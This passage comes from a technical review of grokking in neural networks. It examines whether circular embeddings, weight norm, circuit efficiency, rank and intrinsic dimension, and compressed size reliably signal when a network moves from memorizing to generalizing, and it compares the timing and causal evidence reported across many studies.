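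| Persistent homology | networks without attention, addition | at about the same time |
| Synchronization of hidden units | transformers, multiplication | 405 to 1,960 steps before, on average |

These figures come from different networks and different definitions of the jump, so they do not establish a single sequence of events. An early signal is also not necessarily a sign of generalization. In the first version of a paper on modular addition, Sivasankar claimed that synchronization was a cause of grokking and the earliest available predictor that the circular solution was forming. Sivasankar withdrew the first claim after finding that the supporting experiment had never changed synchronization, and the second because networks fit the training set even earlier. In the new experiments, all 179 networks that grokked had fitted their training set first, and on average they did so before they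 synchronized. Any quantity that changes while a network memorizes will therefore seem to predict grokking. The time of synchronization also poorly predicted when a particular network would grok, with a rank correlation of only 0.18.

Measuring the embeddings at the jump in test accuracy can also be misleading. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, found that the embeddings keep changing for tens of thousands of steps afterward, as their effective rank falls.

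### Circles in networks that learn without a delay

A circular embedding identifies the type of solution a network learned, whether or not the network grokked. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) compared networks that generalized after a delay with networks that learned steadily. Both kinds ended up with weights concentrated to a similar degree on a few frequencies.

The number of circles depends on how the network is trained. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained on addition modulo 31 with the usual method needed an average of 6.7 of the 15 possible frequencies to recover 95% of their accuracy. Networks trained with another learning rule needed 9.3. A fixed limit on how many frequencies a network can use and still count as "structured" could therefore misclassify one that generalizes well.

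Elhage and colleagues describe a change of axes that does not affect a network's outputs. This change can stretch a circle of embeddings into a thin ellipse, which alters the cosine similarities and the persistence of the loop. The Fourier transform has an advantage over these measures because the change preserves the set of frequencies in the embeddings, although their relative strengths may shift.

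### Looking for structure without knowing the symmetry

The Fourier transform works for modular addition because researchers list the numbers in numerical order, but multiplication needs a different order. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, starting from 3⁰, and multiplying two of these numbers means adding their exponents modulo 6. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Listed in this order, the numbers can lie on an ordinary circle.

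Sivasankar tested how much the order of the inputs matters by analyzing the same activations in several orders. In 59 of 60 networks, synchronization became visible earlier in the order of powers than in numerical or random order. In an artificial layer where every unit used the same frequency, the measure was 1.00 in the order of powers but typically 0.35 in numerical order. A low reading can therefore mean either that the network has no structure or that the researcher listed the inputs in the wrong order.

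*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) raises a related objection, that theories of how networks learn modular addition assume waves are relevant by describing the weights as waves from the outset. Even within modular arithmetic, the best measure can depend on the operation. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that grokking on addition was accompanied by a concentration on few frequencies, while an imbalance between sine and cosine waves was a better sign of grokking on multiplication.

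Persistent homology avoids the problem of order, but it still requires a task with a simple shape. Tang and colleagues also tried it on the MNIST digits, where persistence rose slowly during training, with no sharp change and no dominant loop. Classifying digits has no obvious circular structure, so the missing loop does not indicate memorization.

Spectral entropy measures how evenly activity is spread over the directions in a layer. It can be computed without ordering the inputs or assuming that their embeddings form a particular shape. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) proposes it for tasks where the ordinary Fourier transform does not apply, such as combining rearrangements of five objects. A drop in entropy shows that activity has become concentrated in fewer directions, but researchers still have to find out what those directions represent.

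One can also test relationships between examples, as Liu and colleagues do with parallelograms. This requires knowing which pairs have the same answer, but not why. However, the full count includes pairs outside the training set, and anyone who knows their answers can measure test accuracy directly. Counting only training pairs avoids this requirement but makes the test much less useful, since a network can form those parallelograms simply by fitting its training set.

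One could also search many orders for one that makes the network look structured, but with enough candidates, some order may make even a memorizing network look organized. The choice of order also affects the scores of untrained networks. For multiplication modulo 97, the top 5% of untrained networks scored above 0.24 on Sivasankar's measure in the order of powers, and above 0.05 in numerical order. A search would therefore need a separate baseline from untrained networks for each order, and a check on networks trained with shuffled labels.

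## Weight norm

The weight norm requires no knowledge of the task, unlike the Fourier transform of embeddings. The claim behind this signature is that storing a training set takes larger weights than fitting it with a rule, so the norm should fall when a network switches from memorizing to generalizing.

### Why storage should need larger weights

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) set out the argument in detail in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They use "circuit" to mean a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into output scores. Suppose a network contains two circuits that each answer every training example correctly, one by storing the examples and the other by applying the rule.

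1. Training does not stop at correct answers. The usual loss for classifiers keeps falling as the correct answer's score rises further above the others, and higher scores take larger weights.
2. Weight decay pushes the weights down. Training settles where the two pressures balance, and the circuit that gets high scores from small weights ends up stronger. Varma and colleagues call such a circuit efficient.
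3. A memorizing circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because it gets each new example wrong until the weights change to store it.
4. A rule already gives the right answer for a new example, so its efficiency does not depend on the size of the training set.
5. Above a critical dataset size, the rule is the more efficient circuit, and weight decay shifts the network toward it. If the network learns the rule more slowly than it memorizes, this shift comes after it has fitted the training set, which produces grokking.

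For example, suppose each stored example adds 2 to the squared norm needed for a given score, while the rule needs 1,000 regardless of the number of examples. Storing the examples then requires a smaller norm than the rule only if there are fewer than 500.

The third step holds for the polygons in the toy model of Henighan and colleagues, where the norm needed for exact storage grows faster than the number of examples. The trained networks' norm falls beyond about 30 examples, which looks like the predicted switch but is weak evidence for the fifth step. The fall began while a memorizing solution still fitted the training data better, and the networks that had learned features barely fitted their data.

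### Tests of circuit efficiency

Varma and colleagues tested the third and fourth steps on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels, so that those networks could only memorize. To get networks that used the rule, they trained others on large datasets and kept the ones in which the waves of the circular solution made up more than 95% of the output scores. For a given output score, the norm of the memorizing networks rose with the number of training examples, while the norm of the networks that used the rule stayed flat.

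Varma and colleagues also used this argument to predict an effect they call ungrokking, which to their knowledge nobody had reported. If a network has already grokked and training continues on too small a part of the data, storing those examples takes a smaller weight norm than computing the rule, so the network should lose the rule. They trained networks on the full table of sums, then continued on subsets of different sizes. Test accuracy stayed high with larger subsets and fell to almost zero with smaller ones, with a sharp change in between. Forgetting usually involves training on new material, but here the researchers had only removed examples.

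The strength of weight decay had almost no effect on where the change occurred. The theory predicts this, because the critical size depends only on which circuit is more efficient, and stronger weight decay penalizes both circuits.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture. Varma and colleagues ran 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples each, and at least six still generalized only partially long after fitting their training sets, including one that reached 83% test accuracy. The theory allowed this outcome but did not require it, so ungrokking is the stronger confirmation.

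### A range of norms that generalize

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) trained a network to the lowest loss it could reach while rescaling the weights after every step to keep their norm fixed, then repeated this for other norms. The training loss was high at very small norms and near zero above a certain norm, which made an L-shaped curve when plotted against the norm. The test loss curve was U-shaped, with its lowest values in an intermediate range that they call the Goldilocks zone.

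A network that starts above this range quickly finds a memorizing solution and stays there unless something shrinks its weights. Weight decay of strength γ shrinks the norm roughly in proportion to exp(−γt), where t is the training time. To get from a starting norm w₀ down to the best norm w_c therefore takes about

t = ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

Liu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate another of the same shape and confirmed that the time it took to generalize was inversely proportional to the weight decay, so halving the weight decay doubled the delay. The time it took to fit the training set did not depend on the weight decay.

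Starting with unusually large weights and training on little data also produced grokking in tasks that normally do not show it. These tasks used 1,000 MNIST digits, film reviews (with starting weights six times the standard size) and the properties of molecules (three times). Conversely, holding the norm at a small value almost eliminated grokking on an arithmetic task. These interventions show that the norm can affect *when* a network generalizes, not just that the two are correlated.

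These results do not give a weight norm that separates networks that generalize from those that don't. The Goldilocks zone widened with more data, and in a toy network for addition, it lay at larger norms when the embeddings were random than when they were evenly spaced on a line. Finding the zone also requires the test loss, which already shows whether the network generalizes.

### Shrinking the norm at zero loss

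Musat asks what path a network takes after it fits its training set. The simplest case is a model with two weights that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and learns addition from the single example 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example. Starting from (−1, 1), the weights first moved to about (0, 2), which fits the example but adds other numbers incorrectly. Weight decay then moved them slowly along the line of perfect fits to (1, 1), the correct rule for addition, reducing the squared norm from 4 to 2.

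Musat proves that something similar happens in much larger networks. Near the set of zero-loss solutions, the gradient of the loss becomes perpendicular to the set. The loss then only holds the network near the set, while weight decay moves it along the set in the direction that shrinks the norm fastest. The proof assumes a smooth network with enough weights to memorize its data, and applies in the limit of very small weight decay and learning rate. In small networks that learned modular addition, the changes in the weights matched the predicted direction best while the networks were grokking.

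The theorem explains why the norm falls after memorization, but not why the solution with the smallest norm should be the right one. Suppose the rule is "double the first number and ignore the second", and the only training example has the inputs 2 and 1 and the answer 4. The correct weights are (2, 0), with a squared norm of 4. The weights (1.6, 0.8) also fit the example, and their squared norm is 3.2, so weight decay would lead the model away from the rule.

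### The same competition in double descent

*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu et al., 2024) extends circuit efficiency to networks of different sizes. In experiments on addition modulo 113, larger transformers could memorize more examples but needed fewer to grok. A transformer with a hidden size of 64 needed about 3,000 examples to reach nearly perfect validation accuracy, compared with 4,000 for one with a hidden size of 32.

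These two trends can produce double descent. With a small training set, the smallest networks cannot store every example, so they learn part of the rule to reduce their training loss. Somewhat larger networks can store every example, and storage is still more efficient than the rule, so test accuracy drops. In still larger networks, the critical dataset size falls below the number of training examples, so they learn the rule. With a large training set, the drop does not occur, and test accuracy rises with network size. Huang and colleagues predicted that a harder rule would make the drop more pronounced, and found this when they replaced a + b with (a + b)².

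Their results also complicate the use of the norm as a signature. In networks too small to memorize everything, test accuracy rose after a delay, much as in grokking, but the norm typically went up. These networks were learning the rule to reduce their training loss, which required larger weights. In grokking, where the training loss was already low, the norm tended to fall.

*Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, Langosco and Krueger, 2023) gives a single account of both phenomena without using the weight norm. It describes three kinds of pattern that compete during training: simple heuristics that the network learns quickly and that generalize, patterns that overfit, and patterns that the network learns more slowly but that generalize well and eventually predominate. In modular division, one quick heuristic is that zero divided by anything is zero, which gives a small early bump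 in test accuracy. The paper's model of training can produce either double descent or grokking when only the number of examples that the first and third kinds can explain is changed.

Davies and colleagues also predicted that grokking should occur with larger networks as well as with longer training. They trained transformers of different widths on division modulo 97 for 400,000 steps each. Networks of moderate width fitted the training set without generalizing, and wider ones generalized. Davies and colleagues only speculate that weight decay speeds up generalization by hindering memorization. Competition between a fast solution and a slow one can therefore account for both phenomena even if something other than the norm determines which solution the network ends up with.

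### One function, many norms

A more basic objection is that the norm is not a property of the function a network computes. Take a network with two weights,

y = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x)

and set both to 1. Now multiply w₁ by 10 and w₂ by 1/10. Because ReLU(10x) is 10 times ReLU(x), every output stays the same, but the squared norm rises from 2 to 100.01. The same rescaling works for two whole layers, provided that any biases in the first layer are also multiplied by 10. If each layer starts with a squared norm of 1, the total again goes from 2 to about 100.

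The norm can change in other ways without affecting what the network has learned. Liu and colleagues note that one can always add nonzero weights that don't affect a network's output. Multiplying the last layer by 10 changes the scores but not which answer scores highest, so the accuracy on any dataset stays the same.

Weight decay removes some of this freedom. If the two weights in the example are a and 1/a, their squared norm is a² + 1/a², which is smallest when a = 1. Training with weight decay therefore tends to balance the layers, so a later fall in the norm is less likely to come from rescaling alone. Without weight decay, or early in training, the balance can still depend on the starting weights.

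### Generalizing while the norm rises

Grokking does not require weight decay or a falling norm. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), Prakash and Martin report that Golechha observed grokking in 2024 without weight decay and with a rising norm. They found the same in a network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. Varma and colleagues accept that such cases make their explanation incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent itself favors efficient circuits, but more weakly than weight decay does, which would also explain why grokking takes longer without weight decay.

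Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, replaced weight decay with other penalties, including the L1 norm and the nuclear norm. The L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, favors solutions with many zeros. The nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, favors low-rank matrices. Networks trained on addition modulo 97 grokked with either penalty. With the L1 penalty, the ordinary weight norm increased even as the networks generalized.

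In the example of doubling the first number, the correct weights (2, 0) have an L1 norm of 2, while the weights (1.6, 0.8) have an L1 norm of 2.4. An L1 penalty therefore leads to the correct rule, whereas weight decay leads away from it. Notsawo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the delay before generalization is proportional to 1/(αβ), where α is the learning rate and β is the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues had found an inverse relation for weight decay, and this result extends it to any penalty that favors the right solution. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) similarly treats the weight norm as just one measure of complexity that can give rise to grokking.

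The norm and the test error can also fall together without the model finding the rule. Notsawo and colleagues trained a model to recover a list of 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 measurements. With a small L1 penalty, the model first fitted the measurements and much later found the correct list. With weight decay alone and large starting weights, the test error, measured against the correct list, dropped abruptly as the norm shrank, but the model never found the list. Such drops occurred even when there were too few measurements for any method to succeed.

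### Timing

Even where weight decay drives grokking, the norm may be a poor early warning of it. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, set the warning to trigger when the norm fell below 75% of its value at step 3,000, and counted a network as having grokked when its accuracy on held-out data passed 95%. The norm here was the sum of the norms of the separate weight matrices, which differs slightly from the overall norm. In eight runs on modular multiplication, the warning came after grokking every time, by 450 steps on average.

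In a harder task, combining rearrangements of five objects, the flag came 12,600 steps before the network grokked at step 20,200. That was a single run, but it shows that the order can reverse. A threshold of 90% instead of 75% would also have raised the flag earlier, so the delay does not prove that the norm began to fall only after the network generalized.

### Anti-grokking

In the standard experiments, training ends soon after the network generalizes. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained networks for much longer and found that generalization can disappear. Their main network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits without weight decay. Its test accuracy peaked at about a million steps, then fell to about 50% by ten million, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The test accuracy of a transformer trained on modular addition fell from an average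 of 97% to 68%. Both networks stayed well above chance, which is 10% for the digits and below 1% for the sums, although Prakash and Martin describe the result as a collapse to chance.

The collapse has been called anti-grokking. Unlike ungrokking, it happens without a change to the training set. Circuit efficiency does not predict it in the digit network, because that network had no weight decay to favor one circuit over another.

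Most of the measures tested did not detect the collapse in generalization. In the main experiment, the weight norm rose throughout training, both while the network learned to generalize and while it lost that ability. The share of inactive neurons also kept rising. The change in outputs when 10% of the weights are set to zero stayed low, although low values are supposed to indicate a solution that generalizes.

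Two measures from WeightWatcher, an analysis tool Martin developed, did change. Both use the eigenvalues of WᵀW, where W is a layer's weight matrix. These eigenvalues measure how strongly the layer responds along different directions.

- A correlation trap is an eigenvalue that remains far too large after the entries of W have been randomly shuffled. Random matrix theory predicts how large the eigenvalues of a shuffled matrix should be. Since shuffling destroys any pattern in the arrangement of the weights, a trap points to weights of unusual size.
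- The exponent α describes how quickly the number of large eigenvalues falls off. The theory behind the tool puts the ideal value at 2.

| Measure | Before generalizing | Best test accuracy | After the collapse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traps, digits (first layer) | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Traps, modular addition (average per layer) | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |
| α, digits | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| α, modular addition | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
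| Weight norm, digits (separate run) | 17.5 | 16.8 | 27.6 |

Only the traps behaved the same way in both tasks. In modular addition, α returned almost to its starting value, so it could not distinguish a network that had lost the rule from one that had not yet learned it. A trap is a warning sign of collapse but does not prove it. With a little weight decay, the digit network developed two traps in its first layer and one in its second, but its test accuracy fell only slightly.

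The last row comes from a run with smaller starting weights, where the norm did rise sharply during the collapse. But the norm alone doesn't show whether many weights grew slightly or one grew a lot. The squared norm rises by 21 if 10,000 weights each grow from 0.1 to 0.11, or if a single weight grows from 0.1 to about 4.6. Only the second change would be likely to create a trap. In the collapsed digit network, one first-layer weight had reached about −14.8, and the layer's strongest direction had come to look like a handwritten 8. Prakash and Martin interpret this as memorization of typical training digits.

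### Within one run and between models

The norm is most informative within a single training run with weight decay, after the training loss has leveled off. The architecture and data are then constant, so a sustained fall in the norm shows that the network is fitting the same examples with smaller weights. On modular addition, where separate experiments have identified the rule and measured the weight norm it requires, such a fall is good evidence that the network is moving away from memorization. On a new task, the solution with smaller weights could still be the wrong one. A rise is harder to interpret because it can accompany more confident predictions, real learning or a collapse.

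The weight norm is much weaker evidence when comparing two finished models, even if they share an architecture and a task. In the experiments of Varma and colleagues, the norm needed for a given score varied considerably across random seeds among networks that used the rule, perhaps because they used different frequencies. It varied even more among memorizing networks, and the most efficient of these needed a smaller norm than networks that had learned the rule, so no single cutoff could have sorted the networks correctly. When models differ in size, starting weights or training length, the norm reflects those differences too.

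## Dimension and rank while a network groks

The weight norm measures how large the weights are, but not how many directions they use. The singular values of a weight matrix give the strength of its response along its main directions, and the norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. A matrix with singular values 10, 0, 0 and 0 therefore has the same norm as one with 5, 5, 5 and 5, although the first responds to one direction of its input and the second to four. Researchers who count these directions agree that the number falls in networks that grok, but disagree about whether it falls before, during or after test accuracy rises.

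### Participation ratio, effective rank and intrinsic dimension

The participation ratio counts the directions in a set of hidden vectors. It uses the variances μ₁, …, μ_d of the vectors along their main axes, which are the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix:

participation ratio = (Σᵢ μᵢ)² / Σᵢ μᵢ²

For the eigenvalues 4, 4, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is 10²/34 = 2.94. All four directions carry variance, but the two weaker ones count for less. Four equal eigenvalues would give 4, and a single nonzero one would give 1.

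Effective rank applies the same idea to the singular values of a weight matrix. One divides each singular value by their sum to get its share pᵢ, then computes

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Some researchers square the singular values before computing the effective rank. A matrix with singular values 2, 2, 1 and 1 has an effective rank of 3.78 without squaring and 3.30 with squaring, while the participation ratio of the squared values is 2.94. Values from papers that use different formulas are therefore not directly comparable.

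Intrinsic dimension, which Ross and colleagues measure around single images, here describes a whole set of hidden vectors. It allows for curved sets, so a circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but a participation ratio of 2. A curve that winds around five equally strong circles at once, like the embeddings in the circular solution to modular addition, also has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but its participation ratio is 10.

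TwoNN, a common estimator of dimension, compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors. In d dimensions, the second neighbor is more than x times as far away as the first for a fraction x⁻ᵈ of the points. With x = 2, that is half of the points in one dimension but only one in 1,024 in ten dimensions. TwoNN finds the d that best fits the observed ratios.

None of these measures depends on the overall size of the vectors or weights, but the change of axes that Elhage and colleagues describe can alter the participation ratio, the effective rank and TwoNN's estimate.

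### Why a rule should need fewer directions

Modular addition shows why a rule can use few directions. Take one candidate answer c and write the network's score for it in a grid, with a row for each value of a and a column for each value of b. In the circular solution with a single frequency k, and with θ = 2πk/p, the entries are

cos(θ(a + b − c)) = cos(θa) · cos(θ(b − c)) − sin(θa) · sin(θ(b − c))

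Each term is a row pattern multiplied by a column pattern, so the grid has rank 2. The row patterns, cos(θa) and sin(θa), are the same for every c, so two directions in the embedding of a are enough for all the answers. Five frequencies need ten directions. With p = 113, a grid of arbitrary scores generally has rank 113, so reproducing it exactly would take 113 directions.

However, a lookup table only needs the right answer to score highest, which can take fewer directions than reproducing exact scores. In the toy model of Henighan and colleagues, polygons can store many examples in two dimensions, but this requires large weights. Weight decay therefore favors memorizing networks that spread their examples over more directions. Random starting weights are also spread over nearly all directions, and a network can memorize without removing them. A memorizing network could therefore plausibly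 have a high dimension, but it does not need one, and other networks can have one too.

### When the dimension falls

*How to Tame Grokking* (Kazanskii, 2026) reports the earliest fall in dimension. In networks without attention that learned addition modulo 97, the participation ratio of the deepest hidden layer dropped below half its starting value after about 15,000 to 25,000 steps, but the networks grokked only after about 250,000 to 500,000. In the four runs used to calculate the delay, the drop occurred at 19,100 steps on average and grokking at 283,400. The participation ratio changed much less in the shallower layers.

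*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* also reports an early fall in activations, but with a much shorter lead. It uses the entropy of the variances in the layer before the output, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In a one-layer transformer, this entropy fell below about 0.61 in all ten runs, on average 1,020 steps before test accuracy reached 99%. In a layer of 128 units, 0.61 would correspond to about 19 equally strong directions. The threshold came from these same runs, and a task that combines rearrangements of five objects had a different threshold, 0.655.

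Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022) used TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension of last-layer activations in transformers trained on modular division, in *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*. The dimension dropped suddenly as validation accuracy rose. Its lowest value averaged 8.53 in networks that grokked and 16.16 in those that did not within 40,000 steps. In slower runs with little training data, the dimension first rose as the network began to generalize, then fell below its earlier level.

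Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024) followed all the weight matrices of a one-layer transformer much like that of Nanda and colleagues. In *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, they found that low-rank structure began to appear in the matrices just as the validation loss dropped. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same timing when networks grok image classification.

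Truong measured how long after grokking the embedding matrix takes to reach its final effective rank. The main experiments used small networks without attention, trained on addition and multiplication modulo 59 with the overall weight norm held fixed. The matrix reached its final effective rank a median of 18,000 steps after grokking for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, about as long as the networks had taken to grok. In the networks that grokked fastest on addition, effective rank fell from about 50 at grokking to about 7.

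Measuring effective rank at the transition therefore overstated the final rank by a factor of three to five. It could also hide differences between networks. At two neighboring norm settings, the effective rank was 46 and 48 at the transition but 42 and 12 after long training. At the setting that ended at 42, test accuracy leveled off near 99% and never reached 100%.

| Source | Quantity | How the fall is dated | Timing relative to generalization |
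| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kazanskii | Participation ratio of the deepest hidden layer's activations | First step below half the starting value | About 264,000 steps before |
| *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* | Entropy of activations before the output layer | First step below 0.61 | About 1,020 steps before |
| Brown and colleagues | Intrinsic dimension of last-layer activations | Visible drop | At the same time, sometimes after a brief rise |
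| Yunis and colleagues | Effective rank of all weight matrices | Visible start of the fall | At the same time |
| Truong | Effective rank of the embedding matrix | First step after grokking with at most 10% of the remaining fall to go | 17,000 to 18,000 steps after |

### Which disagreements are real

Much of the dispute comes from how researchers date the fall in dimension. Suppose a layer's dimension starts at 40, drops to 18 by step 20,000, stays there until step 280,000 and then falls to 6. It is 14 at step 285,000, when test accuracy passes 90%, and 6.8 at step 300,000. Kazanskii's rule dates the fall to just before step 20,000. Someone looking for a sharp drop near grokking would choose step 280,000. Truong's rule gives step 300,000, which is 15,000 steps after grokking.

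Kazanskii's results may follow a curve of this kind. The paper describes a dimension that stays high for most of training and collapses near grokking, but in its measurements the dimension halves far earlier. Both can be true only if the dimension falls by more than half early on, levels off, and then falls again near grokking.

Truong's results conflict less with those of Yunis and colleagues than they seem to, because Yunis and colleagues date the start of the fall in rank and Truong dates its end. Truong's rule covers only steps after grokking, so it cannot give a negative lag. The lag also depends on the tolerance. For addition, it was 24,750 steps when the rule required 95% of the remaining fall and 11,500 when it required 80%.

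Truong also measured how much of the total fall was complete when the network grokked. The share was 87% in a transformer without LayerNorm, an operation that rescales each hidden vector to a standard size. Adding only LayerNorm reduced the share to 25%. In a network without attention, the share was 66%. Most of the compression can therefore happen before grokking, even when the last part takes much longer. These shares come from few runs of at most 60,000 steps, so the direction of the LayerNorm effect is more reliable than its size.

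Truong tested one explanation for this effect, that LayerNorm delays compression by making the network insensitive to the size of its embeddings. Truong decided before the test which results would support this explanation. A simpler operation that only rescaled the embeddings did not delay compression (90% of the fall was complete at grokking), so some other part of LayerNorm must be responsible.

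Kazanskii's and Truong's results are also compatible, because they measured different parts of the network. Deep activations could change early and the embedding matrix late, which would fit Kazanskii's finding of little change in shallow layers. Settling the order would require measuring both in the same runs, using the same rule.

The timing of the drop in rank relative to grokking depends on the task. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) found that the two largest singular values of the attention matrices on modular arithmetic were nearly equal before grokking, and that one became dominant as the network generalized. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) applies a similar analysis to Dyck, a task about nested brackets, and SCAN, which turns commands into sequences of actions. On both tasks, the gap between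 the two largest singular values was still small at grokking and kept growing long afterward. By step 20,000 of one Dyck run, the largest was about 1.24 and the second was below 0.001. On Dyck and SCAN, the low rank therefore looks like a consequence of grokking.

Xu also reports that training follows a nearly one-dimensional path, with 68% to 83% of the variance in the attention weights along one direction. This is the dimension of the path through weight space, not of the network's weights or activations at any one time. Networks trained without weight decay also followed fairly concentrated paths.

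### Why rank can keep falling

Weight decay alone does not change effective rank, because it shrinks all the singular values of a matrix by the same factor. The rank falls when the loss keeps restoring the directions the network uses while the others fade. With a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1, a direction that the loss does not restore halves in strength about every 700 steps, or about every 7,000 steps with weight decay of 0.1. The rank can therefore keep falling after the network has learned the rule, as unused directions decay.

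*Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) notes that if a normalization step removes the effect of a matrix's overall size, shrinking that matrix need not make the network's function any simpler. The paper therefore proposes a penalty on rank that still allows the loss to restore useful directions.

The rank can also fall again after it has leveled off. In some of Truong's networks with weak weight decay, the effective rank of the embeddings was about 22 at grokking and stayed level until much later, when the weight norm roughly doubled and the rank fell to about 4. The final rank therefore depends on how long training runs.

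Low rank can accompany generalization even without weight decay. When Yunis and colleagues trained a network without it on 90% of the addition table, the network generalized and developed low-rank weights from the beginning of training, although its weight norm was much higher than that of a network that had grokked. Rank was a better sign of generalization than norm in this comparison, but Yunis and colleagues caution that high-rank solutions might also generalize.

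### Penalizing extra dimensions

Kazanskii added a penalty to the training loss to test whether a lower dimension *causes* grokking. The penalty is the sum of all but the d* largest eigenvalues, multiplied by an adjustable strength, where d* is a target chosen in advance. With eigenvalues 4, 4, 1 and 1 and a target of 2, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2. Kazanskii introduced the penalty gradually, usually after 2,000 steps, so that the network could begin fitting its training set first.

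In networks without attention, the penalty reduced the average time to grok addition from 362,100 steps to 6,900, a speedup of about 52 times. On modular division, the speedup was about 39 times. Transformers grokked only 1.5 to 2 times faster.

The factor of 52 is relative to a slow baseline with weight decay of 0.1. With weight decay of 1 and no penalty on dimension, grokking took an average of 27,200 steps, and the penalty made it about four times faster than that. The runs with weight decay of 1 also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 43,900 steps.

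The experiment does show that the penalty changes when these networks generalize. Whether it does so by lowering the dimension is less clear, for several reasons:

- A target of 64 dimensions in a layer of 128 worked as well as a target of 16, with grokking at about 7,000 steps in both cases. Larger targets left the layer with a higher dimension but made little difference to the accuracy curves.
- Without the penalty, the dimension also halved early, yet the networks took another 264,000 steps on average to grok. With the penalty, they grokked only 2,000 to 3,000 steps after the dimension halved. Halving the dimension is therefore not enough to trigger grokking.
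- The penalty also falls when activations shrink. If every activation in the example halves, the penalty drops from 2 to 0.5, but the participation ratio stays at 2.94. Normalization limits this effect in Kazanskii's networks, but may not eliminate it.

Too strong a penalty on dimension can delay or prevent grokking. Dimension could still play a causal role, because the network needs some minimum number of directions to represent the rule. In networks without attention, targets of 2 to 8 dimensions gave slower and less consistent results than a target of 16.

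The results for wider transformers are harder to explain this way, because the rule should not need more directions in a wider network. With a target of 4, the penalty helped all five transformers of width 32, but only two of five grokked with it at width 64, and only one of five at width 128. Without the penalty, all five grokked at both of these larger widths. The same setting may be more disruptive in a wider network because the penalty sums over more directions.

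Brown and colleagues found a similar limit in image classifiers. Stronger weight decay or dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, lowered the intrinsic dimension of the last layer. Beyond a certain strength, the dimension kept falling and training accuracy stayed nearly perfect, but validation accuracy fell. The dimension of the early layers had also dropped, which Brown and colleagues suggest kept the networks from extracting enough varied features.

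The opposite intervention gives some evidence that falling entropy helps cause grokking. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, mixing a network's hidden vectors to stop their entropy from falling delayed grokking by 5,020 steps on average. When the researchers also kept the weight norm on its usual course, the delay was 8,304 steps, so a change in the norm cannot explain it. But mixing hidden vectors may also interfere with the network's calculation. The paper also reports networks without attention that did not grok even though their entropy fell.

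A better test of Kazanskii's penalty would compare it with one of similar strength that reduces variance in all directions equally. If only the original penalty sped up grokking, the case for dimension as a cause would be much stronger.

### Complexity as compressed size

Counting the directions a network uses can miss information held in precise weight values, as when a network stores many examples as the corners of a polygon. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates how much information a network contains by compressing its weights.

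The argument starts from description length, the number of bits needed for the model plus the bits needed to correct its errors on the data. A lookup table leaves no errors to correct, but it grows with the number of answers it stores, while a rule has a fixed length however many examples it covers. For addition modulo 113, training on 20% of the pairs gives about 2,550 examples. If the answers had no pattern, storing them would take about 6.8 bits each, or 17,400 bits in total.

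An ordinary compression program hardly detects the difference, because trained weights still contain a lot of random detail. DeMoss and colleagues therefore simplify the network first:

1. They replace weight matrices with low-rank approximations where this saves space.
2. They round the remaining numbers to a coarse grid.
3. They check that the training loss has changed by less than a chosen limit.
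4. They compress the result with a standard program, search for the settings that give the smallest file, and use its size as the measure of complexity.

On modular arithmetic, complexity rose while networks memorized and fell as they generalized. Without regularization, complexity stayed high and the networks never generalized. Complexity rose and fell in the same way under different limits on the change in loss.

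Effective rank fell during generalization, but in networks without regularization it stayed near its maximum throughout training. A high effective rank therefore does not distinguish a memorizing network from an untrained one. Compressed size can, because an untrained network performs no useful calculation, so simplification can remove most of its weights with little effect on the loss.

DeMoss and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on the entropy of the singular values. These networks grokked and ended up with the lowest effective rank and the smallest compressed size. Training also included weight decay and random noise in the weights, and weight decay alone was enough for grokking. The result therefore shows that the combination produces simpler networks, but not that lower rank caused them to generalize.

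The compressed size is only an upper limit on a network's true complexity, and it depends on the method of simplification. When rounding was the only simplification, the rise and fall did not show up in networks trained with ordinary weight decay on addition and subtraction. Even for the most compressible networks, the files were too large for the theory's bound on test error to rule out complete failure.

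## Networks trained on true labels and on shuffled labels

Researchers compare an image classifier trained on true labels with one trained on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. They start with a network known to have memorized its labels because image classification, unlike modular addition, has no known rule to look for. Both networks have the same architecture and train on the same images, so any consistent difference in geometry must come from the labels.

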